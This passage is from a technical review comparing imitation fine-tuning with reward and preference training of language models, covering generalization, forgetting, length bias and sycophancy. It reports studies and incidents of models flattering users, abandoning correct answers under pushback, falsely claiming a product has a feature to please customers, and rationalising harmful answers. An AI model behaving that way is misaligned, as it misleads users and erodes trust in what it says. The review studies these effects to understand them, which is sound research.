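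Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's average score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people saw no improvement. In a study, 283 participants each wrote something with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. They chose this assistant's replies over the original assistant's 50.6% of the time. For the assistant trained with the imitation-trained user, the figure was 58.1%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That assistant also won 57.3% of its comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing model.

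The reward, the judges and the algorithm were the same for both assistants, so the difference must come from the conversations they were trained on. The role-playing user was cooperative and wrote tidy messages, while real people hold back information and change direction. Using a larger model for the role-play didn't significantly help, but using a larger imitation-trained user did. In an automatic test on real users' requests, the assistant's win rate over the original rose from 67.9% with a 7-billion-parameter user to 75.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

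Suh and colleagues didn't compare GRPO with SFT on the best simulated conversations. The 58.1% therefore measures what a reward added to a finished chat model, and imitation might have produced some of that gain. On the automatic test, the imitation-trained user's advantage over role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not significant in mathematics or coding.

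## Whether imitation catches up when it gets the same data

GRPO with eight replies per prompt trains a model on eight texts where SFT usually uses one, and the model generates all eight itself. If it ends up better than the SFT model, the reward may explain only part of the difference. Several experiments try to separate the effect of the reward from that of the data by training the imitation model on as much text as the reward method uses, or on the same text. Most of them use mathematics and puzzles, where a program can count the correct answers.

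### The claim that imitation memorizes

Researchers often say that SFT memorizes its examples while RL learns rules that carry over to new situations. The phrase comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which changed the rules of two tasks after training. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

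The team first ran SFT on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute for each. The table shows performance under the changed rules, in per cent. For navigation, this is the percentage of correct steps.

| Task | Before | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
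| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The same thing happened when only the appearance of the cards changed. Success on red suits started at 23.6%, and training on black suits raised it to 41.2% with PPO but lowered it to 13.7% with SFT.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is roughly what one would expect from these demonstrations. The answer in every one was a compass direction, so the model had no examples of any other kind of answer. The experiment doesn't show how SFT would have done with demonstrations that followed several different rules.

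PPO's gains also depended on a checker that responded to each attempt and let the model try again. PPO improved by 5.99 points on the changed card rules with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round and the same compute. PPO also needed SFT first, because the untuned model's rambling answers were impossible to score. SFT and PPO had the same starting model and compute in this comparison, but they learned from different text.

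### Matching the number of answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) matched the amount of text in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of other questions, on subjects including science, planning and everyday physics. GRPO, with eight answers per problem, raised the average score on these sets from 33.8 to 43.8.

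The SFT models were trained on the same pool of problems. The answers they were trained to imitate came from the larger Qwen3-14B, the GRPO-trained model, or a mixture of the two.

| Answers used for SFT | All from Qwen3-14B | All from the RL-trained model | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem, about 15,000 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| As many answers as in the RL run, about 138,000 | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

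SFT on one correct answer per problem matched RL on mathematics but scored lower on everything else. Hou and colleagues then increased the SFT data to about 39,600 correct answers, as many as the model had produced during RL, and the general score rose to just below RL's. Adding about 98,600 wrong answers, so that the total number of answers also matched RL's, closed the rest of the gap. Extra training steps don't explain this gain, since three passes over the correct answers alone took almost as much compute and gave a worse result.

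Imitating wrong answers can help, even though GRPO makes them less likely, because a wrong final number can follow a lot of sound reasoning. Two AI graders judged the intermediate steps mostly correct in 82% and 91% of the wrong answers they checked. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones left the score about the same, at 43.4. Imitating bad replies probably wouldn't help in the support chat, where a reply that asks for the account number again contains little worth imitating.

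Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more answers per problem to the variety of methods in them. They had an AI model label the methods used in each solution, which yielded 138 methods in total. One answer per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, and eight answers covered 132. Models trained on the larger sets also used the rarer methods more often on questions outside mathematics.

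The case for imitation is weaker, though, because the answers came from the RL-trained model. Given enough samples from any model, SFT should come close to reproducing it, so 43.7 against 43.8 mainly shows that SFT can copy the result of RL once someone has run it. With the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B, SFT reached only 36.7. The best mixture took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model, and its lead of 0.6 over RL is within the margin of error. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

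The gap was smaller for another starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base. RL scored 42.5, SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 39.7, and an equal mixture of the two sources scored 42.6.

Three of the 12 tests supplied about four fifths of RL's gain in the general score, while scores on five others changed by a point or less. On MMLU-Pro, one of the three, the untrained model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give on questions with up to ten options. RL raised the score to 45.7%, and SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem lowered it to 1.1%. A model that scores so far below guessing is probably failing to give its answer in a form the test can score. Some of RL's apparent improvement in reasoning on new subjects may therefore be better formatting.

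GRPO learns nothing from groups with tied scores, so RL in effect also filters its training problems, whereas SFT trains on everything in its dataset. Hou and colleagues cut the SFT data by a third, keeping only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL, and SFT then did better on the general tests. For models that take both images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection, and filters the SFT data to narrow the gap.

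### When SFT carries over to new subjects

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues asked under what conditions SFT generalizes. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning from a larger model, keeping only correct solutions. After one pass over the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but little or not at all elsewhere, as in earlier studies. Over eight passes, its scores in several other subjects first fell, then rose above their starting level. Stopping training early would have suggested that SFT doesn't generalize.

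The choice of examples mattered as much as the length of training. The table shows the final scores after SFT on different data. The last column is a reward model's average score for open-ended chat replies, and the other columns are percentages.

| Training examples | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
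| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| Correct solutions with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| Lower-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 | −0.45 |
| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

Training on long reasoning about a simple number game improved a model's performance in programming and science more than training on ordinary solutions to varied mathematics problems did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking. Smaller models trained on the same data tended to write long reasoning without benefiting from it.

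Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning produced better chat replies in all three models compared (second and third rows). Training on the long reasoning also made models less safe, because they sometimes justified answering harmful requests, for instance by reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes.

Ren and colleagues also found that repeating a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number of training steps, a model trained for eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on the science questions, while one trained for a single pass over 20,000 scored 46.8%. Hou and colleagues found the opposite with their repeated answers. The results may be compatible, because Hou and colleagues' large dataset included eight different answers to each problem, so the model still trained on each problem several times.

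An SFT model that scores well may still be a poor starting point for RL. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of the SFT loss on logic puzzles, each followed by identical RL. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the version with the best score before RL had the worst score after it. The researchers then gave less weight to a token when the model itself was unlikely to write what followed it in the demonstration. On the same demonstrations, this raised the model's score after RL from 13.1% to 38.3%.

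### Using the same weak replies

Preference training can learn from replies that are no better than the model's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started with a public set of preference pairs and removed every reply written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models with SFT on the chosen replies or with DPO on the pairs. They averaged the results over eight tests, including AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of open-ended replies.

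| Model | Training | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 57.8 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SFT on chosen replies | 54.0 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO on pairs | 59.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 63.9 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on chosen replies | 56.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO on pairs | 64.5 | 26.3 |

SFT lowered the quality of both models towards that of the weaker replies. DPO used the same prompts and chosen replies and improved both models slightly. It had more information, because its data also included the rejected replies and showed which reply in each pair was better. The experiment was designed to test the effect of this contrast, so training on it is another way to make up for weak demonstrations, besides giving SFT more good text.

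Geng and colleagues made the effect easier to see by counting bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 per reply. After SFT on replies with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO with three-heading replies preferred to two-heading ones, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the count to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both replies had three headings left it at 6.1.

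No reply in the training data had more than three headings. The pairs taught the model that more headings are better, but not how many are too many. Training on such pairs can therefore take a model beyond its examples, but it can also make the model go too far. Similarly, a support model trained on pairs in which the chosen reply is slightly more apologetic might end up apologizing in every sentence.

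Another test used the 8-billion-parameter model's own replies as the chosen ones and the 3-billion-parameter model's replies as the rejected ones. DPO raised the larger model's average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own replies lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the chosen and rejected replies swapped lowered it to 63.2.

The team then tried the idea on a full training recipe. Tülu 3, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, had been trained with DPO on replies from many models, some with over 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o had scored those replies at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues went back to the version of Tülu 3 that had received only SFT and kept the original prompts, but they took every chosen reply from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected reply from one with 1.5 billion, without using a judge. The average score over 11 tests rose from 57.2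 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 with the original preference data. GPT-4o preferred the larger Qwen model's reply in 80.5% of pairs.

Why would two weak models point a stronger one in the right direction? Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let α measure how closely a model's parameters line up with the correct ones, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. Training a student to prefer the labels of teacher *c* to those of a worse teacher *r* can improve it if

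$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where α₀ belongs to the student and *e* measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. Suppose α is 0.8 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the worse one. Their accuracies are then about 80%, 60% and 53%. The left side is 0.072, so the student can improve as long as *e* is below 0.09. With many parameters, unrelated errors rarely line up, so *e* is usually close to zero. Training for too long still teaches the student the teachers' mistakes.

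This has limits with real models. Widening the average gap between chosen and rejected replies, as rated by GPT-4o on a scale of 1 to 5, improved results up to a gap of about 0.55 and made little difference beyond that. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model's replies with those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. Both replies were much better than the student's own, and both became less likely during training. The student plausibly got worse because it was penalized for a reply it should have been learning from. Chosen replies that were too poor also helped less. Replies from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, paired with worse ones from a model a third of its size, raised the average score only to 59.3.

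### Human replies against the model's own

A developer who has only human demonstrations can still create pairs by treating the human reply as the chosen one and the model's own reply as the rejected one. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) does this with a method called SPIN. SPIN trains the model on the pairs with a loss like DPO's, samples new replies from the improved model, and repeats. It assumes that the human reply is better, so nobody judges the replies.

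In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) arrived at nearly the same method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They look for the reward whose best policy, under a KL penalty, makes the human replies most likely. One version of their method trains a separate reward model. Another, called IRFT, leaves the reward implicit, as DPO does. SPIN is a special case of IRFT, which can sample new replies more often than SPIN does.

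Contrasting the human's reply with the model's own adds less than it seems to. In the support chat, suppose the human demonstrates reply A, while the model gives A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%. Without DPO's weighting, each pair raises the logit of the human's reply by 1 and lowers the logit of the model's reply by 1. Averaged over the model's replies, A's logit changes by +0.70, B's by −0.60 and C's by −0.10, which are the same changes as in one step of SFT. Any advantage over SFT must come from DPO's weighting, from using few samples, or from using samples from an earlier version of the model.

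The gains are small too. Li and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already finished SFT and reused 50,000 of its training conversations. Its average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 59.48 to 61.02 after two rounds of SPIN, and to 61.03 with the best version of IRFT. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average was 37.27 after SFT, 37.35 after one round of SPIN, and 37.69 after the best IRFT run. All the methods used the same human replies, but SPIN and IRFT also used text from the model and the compute to generate it.

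A comparison with DPO is more encouraging for SPIN. Without any new labels, SPIN's first round did about as well as DPO trained on 62,000 new preference pairs, and its second round did better on most of the tests.

Li and colleagues also trained on only the chosen replies in a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. On pairs not used in training, the SFT model gave the rejected replies a higher probability than the chosen ones, while the models trained with their two methods correctly favored the chosen replies. In this case, the models learned something from the contrast that imitation had missed, although neither method used the dataset's rejected replies.

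### What each method forgets

A support model that learns a shop's procedures can lose abilities it had before. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics dataset, one with SFT and one with RL. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and to 71.4% with RL. But on a test of common sense, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 30.1% with SFT and to 76.1% with RL. Although the dataset was the same, SFT copied full solutions from a teacher, while RL learned from the model's own attempts.

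Shi and colleagues also compared the models' features, which are recurring patterns of activity inside the networks. SFT quickly added many specialized features, while RL made smaller changes and kept more of the original model's features. They found a small set of features that were more active where RL had fixed the original model's mistakes. Suppressing these features made the RL model worse on several tasks, and strengthening them improved the original model.

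Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that RL causes less forgetting, but that KL divergence doesn't fully predict how much a model forgets. In its experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer science questions in less training with SFT than with RL, but SFT did more damage to the groups of attention heads that the model's old abilities relied on.

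Demonstrations can cause forgetting even when all of them are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a simple mathematical model. In the model, SFT also learns the style of the demonstrations, and the changes needed to learn it disturb older decisions. RL avoids this in the model because it treats equally correct answers alike, much as the policy gradient raised both wordings of reply A in the support chat.

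Developers can reduce forgetting without using a reward by mixing pre-training data into the new training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that this greatly reduces forgetting, even with large training steps. Small steps also help, but then training takes many more of them.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the model answer some of its old prompts again and adds the answers that score well to the SFT data. The paper credits the benefit mainly to the model having written the answers itself. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying the original data, so their quality evidently matters too.

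The strongest challenge to RL's advantage is *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), which chose the settings for ordinary SFT by how well the model kept its old abilities as well as how well it learned the new task. The model then forgot far less than earlier studies of SFT had reported, even though every demonstration still came from outside the model. Choosing settings only by performance on the new task can therefore make SFT look worse than it has to be. This probably doesn't explain all of RL's advantage, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL caused less forgetting even when both methods did equally well on the new task.

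## What reward training changes in a model's conversation

Chat rewards rarely score a reply's manner, such as bluntness or flattery, separately from its content, so training changes manner along with whatever the reward measures. The change depends on which replies developers mark as good and which they mark as bad. A counselling experiment from July 2026 illustrates the effect of the replies marked as bad.

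### Penalizing one fault in a counsellor

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people considering a change, such as drinking less. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should acknowledge that view and still keep the subject open. Counsellors can fail at this by confronting the client with arguments, warnings or unwanted advice, or by capitulating, which means dropping the subject to keep the client comfortable.

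Chen and colleagues tested whether penalizing a model for one of two faults, confronting a client or capitulating to them, teaches it to avoid both. They took 452 moments from transcripts of counselling demonstrations when a client was arguing against change. They trained on 298 of them and kept 142, on different topics, for the final test. Their DPO training sets drew on the same good replies, some from therapists and some written by a language model. The sets differed only in their rejected replies, which were confrontations in one set, capitulations in another, and mixtures of the two in the rest.

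An AI judge then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's, deciding which reply did more to keep change as the goal (persistence) and which better respected the client's freedom to choose (attunement). A score of 0.50 means the two models did equally well. The table shows how often each original model made each mistake, followed by its scores after training with confrontations as the rejected replies.

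| Model | Confronted | Capitulated | Persistence after training | Attunement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Persistence fell in all nine training runs, three for each model. Attunement rose for Qwen3 and Llama but not for Qwen2.5, which had confronted clients most often.

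In one test conversation, a client said they drank five or six beers over a whole evening, not many in a row. The original Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. After training, the model agreed that how the drinking happens matters more than the total. Confronting replies both push the client and stay on the subject, so making them less likely meant the model did less of both. The share of Qwen3's replies containing a directive phrase, such as "you should", fell from 31% to 22%, while their length barely changed. When Chen and colleagues let the model move further from the original by reducing β from 0.5 to 0.05, persistence fell to 0.26 and attunement rose to 0.73.

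They compared more kinds of training on Qwen3:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| SFT on the good replies | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| DPO, penalizing capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DPO, penalizing both equally | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| DPO, penalizing confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Penalizing capitulation had almost no effect because the models rarely capitulated in the first place. The evidence is weak for Qwen2.5 and Llama because their capitulation sets contained only 20 and 47 pairs, respectively.

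Training on scripted bad replies alone didn't work either. DPO taught the model to rank the good reply above the bad one in nearly 80% of pairs, but the model's own replies stayed the same. They changed only after Chen and colleagues added failures sampled from the model, which fits Tajwar and colleagues' finding that preference training works better on a model's own replies. But longer training may explain part of the change, because the scores for the scripted replies are identical to those of a pilot run that used half the step size and made one pass over the data instead of three.

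The prompt asked the model to reflect the client's position without arguing and to keep the session's direction open. It raised attunement far more than DPO did, without a clear loss of persistence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimization causes the loss of persistence and that attunement doesn't require that loss, but the evidence is mixed. The prompt's persistence score of 0.45 is within the margin of error of DPO's 0.40. SFT on the good replies, which didn't penalize any replies, had the lowest persistence, so the good replies may have taught the model to push less.

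Persistence is also hard to judge. Three coders with counselling training hardly agreed when they scored it for single replies (their agreement averaged 0.13, where 1 is perfect). But the majority agreed with the AI judge in 76% of the paired comparisons that had a winner.

### Agreeing with the user

The counselling models became more likely to concede a client's point. Rewarding replies that users like can similarly push a chatbot towards sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth.

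The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it with SFT on ideal replies and then with RL on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable replies.

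OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI did not say how much each one contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the sycophancy. Automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It hadn't asked the testers to look for sycophancy and had no release test that measured it.

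Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even if user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early.

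A small bias in a reward can have a large effect on behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the growth of sycophancy to a covariance between endorsing the user's belief and receiving a high reward. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why. Let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Then, for a given prompt,

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi^*}(A, r)$$

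If agreeing replies score higher on average, the model agrees more often as the penalty weakens. Suppose 20% of a model's replies endorse the user's false belief, and the reward model scores those replies 0.2 higher than the rest. Their share rises to 23% with a penalty weight of β = 1, and to 65% with β = 0.1.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that direct preference optimization (DPO) can make a model agree with users more, even when the preference data doesn't visibly favour agreement. They studied OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its training stages. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then objected in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that the textbook gave a different answer. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT)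 version abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time, and the DPO version did so 32% of the time.

Nearly half of the DPO pairs followed Geng and colleagues' method, with every chosen reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected reply from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. On the same test, the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained only on these pairs gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies lowered that rate to 0.6%.

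The replies showed little sign of this. An AI judge found that 5.9% of the chosen replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the effect. The model had apparently learned a general difference between the two sources, much as Geng and colleagues' model learned to add headings.

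SFT on the chosen replies alone increased agreement less than half as much as DPO did. Six other preference methods, including KTO and SimPO, increased it at least as much as DPO. Most of the effect therefore came from the contrast with the rejected replies.

Preference training may still be a secondary cause of sycophancy overall. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open model families. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies after SFT and after preference training.

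| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Echoing the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning.

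The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. OLMo 3 accounts for three of the four increases. Blank and colleagues also saw Tülu 3's rate fall slightly after its original DPO stage, which used replies from many models. When they replaced those replies with pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to more than double its level after SFT. The source of the pairs seems to matter more than the use of preference training itself. OLMo 3's increase is much smaller in Yang and colleagues' test, perhaps because the SFT version already gave in to their increasingly forceful rebuttals 60.5% of the time.

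This comparison doesn't rule out either SFT or preference training as a contributor to echoing opinions. Other language models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this indirect influence. Rewards that don't use human preferences can also add to the echoing. OLMo 3's final stage of RL, which used verifiable rewards, raised the model's rate of echoing opinions by another 11.7 points.

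### Convincing without being right

A rater who can't check a claim may reward the reply that sounds best. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Machine Bullshit* with a simulated shop, where an assistant had information about the products and the customer saw only the prices. They varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, and compared Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

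| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, and found that its claims had become less connected to those beliefs, so it had not simply become confused about the products. The estimated harm to customers from true but misleading statements also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89, in a regression on how well customers' choices turned out.

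The comparison shows the danger of rewarding a model for a customer's satisfaction before the customer has received the product. It doesn't show whether SFT would have avoided the problem, because the baseline is the model before RLHF.

### Length and variety

Much of the apparent improvement from reward training can come from raters' preference for long answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO's gradient also encourages longer replies when the chosen replies are systematically longer than the rejected ones. AI judges can introduce the same bias. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better reply in each pair, instead of always choosing the larger model's reply, the trained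 model wrote about 200 more characters per reply.

But preference training doesn't always make replies longer. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), the SFT model averaged 1,254 tokens per reply on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. DPO reduced this to 921 and KTO to 516, while another preference method, CPO, raised it to 1,588. DPO's shorter replies were also better, beating GPT-4's in 38.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.9% for the SFT model's.

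Newer reward models can be biased towards short answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model picked the correct answer to school mathematics problems 84% of the time when that answer was long and 50% when it was short. A newer one, Skywork-Qwen-8B, picked the correct answer 71% of the time when it was long and 85% when it was short.

Shorter replies aren't necessarily better. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a model whose answers to multiple-choice questions shrank from 28 words to 15 after DPO. Some of the rejected answers were long and correct, so penalizing them also taught the model not to give reasons.

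Penalizing length directly can also damage accuracy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token in a reply. Under the strongest penalty, the average reply fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether its answers were correct. The same training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged.

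Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalizing length discourages hedging, which makes a reply sound more confident. A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Among 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, they found that replies siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter. In the training experiment, however, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

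Positive-only training made models concentrate on fewer answers in mathematics, but the evidence on variety in chat is less direct. Yoshida and colleagues also measured the perplexity of their Japanese chat models' replies. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text, meaning text to which the original model gives a higher probability. DPO reduced the average perplexity of the calm model's replies from 39.0 to 32.7, so they moved towards wording that was already typical. PPO raised it slightly, to 41.6, but Yoshida and colleagues suspect that PPO produces more dull replies, so perplexity may be a poor measure of dullness.

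Another hint comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured the share of their counselling models' replies that contained a stock phrase for reflecting a client's view, such as "it sounds like". After training against confrontation, this share rose from 54% to 66% for Llama but hardly changed for the two Qwen models. None of these figures measures how much replies to the same prompt differ, which would be the most direct test of variety.

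### Are prohibitions safer than preferences?

Many of these problems start with someone choosing the reply they like better. Cheng argues in the position paper *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (March 2026) that developers should rely more on telling models what is wrong, because no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one reply better than another. That depends on the user, the purpose and many qualities that affect each other. A model trained on comparisons therefore learns simpler features that tend to accompany preferred replies, such as agreement with the user.

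Cheng argues that errors are different because people can check them one at a time. For example, it is wrong to say that Paris is the capital of Germany, no matter who is asking. Cheng draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. Each new prohibition rules out more replies without allowing any back in, so after enough of them, almost any remaining reply should be acceptable.

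Cheng offers no new experiments but cites the success of negative-only training in mathematics and of KTO. Cheng also cites Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and revise its replies according to written principles, which Cheng describes as mainly prohibitions.

The counselling experiment shows a gap in this argument. Training a model against one fault can increase another, even if a list could prohibit both without contradiction. When training made confronting replies less likely, other replies had to become more likely, and some of those conceded the client's point. Penalizing confrontation and capitulation equally didn't solve this, probably because the original model capitulated so rarely that the penalty for it had little effect. A second round of training, using failures sampled after the first, might have worked better.

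The experiment doesn't test prohibitions alone, because every DPO pair also contains a good reply. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may need positive preferences, which exempts much of what people notice in a conversation from the argument. The argument is also harder to apply to the confronting replies, because confrontation is partly a matter of tone and these replies combined a poor tone with something worth keeping.

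Blank and colleagues' results challenge Cheng's argument within the areas it covers, which include factual accuracy. Cheng attributes sycophancy to positive preferences, but imitating the chosen replies produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy, and adding rejected replies produced most of the rest. KTO, which Cheng cites as a success for negative signals, made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did. Cheng also predicts that more capable models will be less sycophantic, but Blank and colleagues found that larger and more capable models often gave in more. However, a rejected reply is a much vaguer signal than an explicit rule, because the pair doesn't show what was wrong with it.

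The argument is stronger when a prohibition names a fault that someone can check. Penalizing unsupported claims made them rare in Stoianov and colleagues' customer-support agent. But a reply with no substance would avoid the penalty too, so their reward also gave credit for covering the facts the human operator gave.

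## Whether the gain holds at other model sizes

Most experiments so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but developers also train models with hundreds of billions. To test whether reward-guided training helps as much at other sizes, researchers apply the same training method to models of several sizes and measure how much each improves from its starting point.

The final score alone can't answer this question. A large model usually starts ahead of a small one, so it would probably also finish ahead if training helped both equally. Even the gain can mislead, because it depends on how close the model already is to the top or bottom of the scale. Suppose that training raises the logit of the right answer by exactly 1, relative to the wrong ones, in three models:

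| Correct before | Correct after | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 | 8% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 | 61% |

If a small model starts at 50% on a benchmark and a large one at 90%, the 100% ceiling makes the gain seem to shrink with model size. On a harder benchmark, where they start at 5% and 50%, the same training seems to help the large model more. Measuring the gain as the share of failures removed favours the stronger model on both benchmarks. Some studies report how often a trained model beats its own starting version. This measure avoids the ceiling of a fixed test, but it doesn't show how good either version is.

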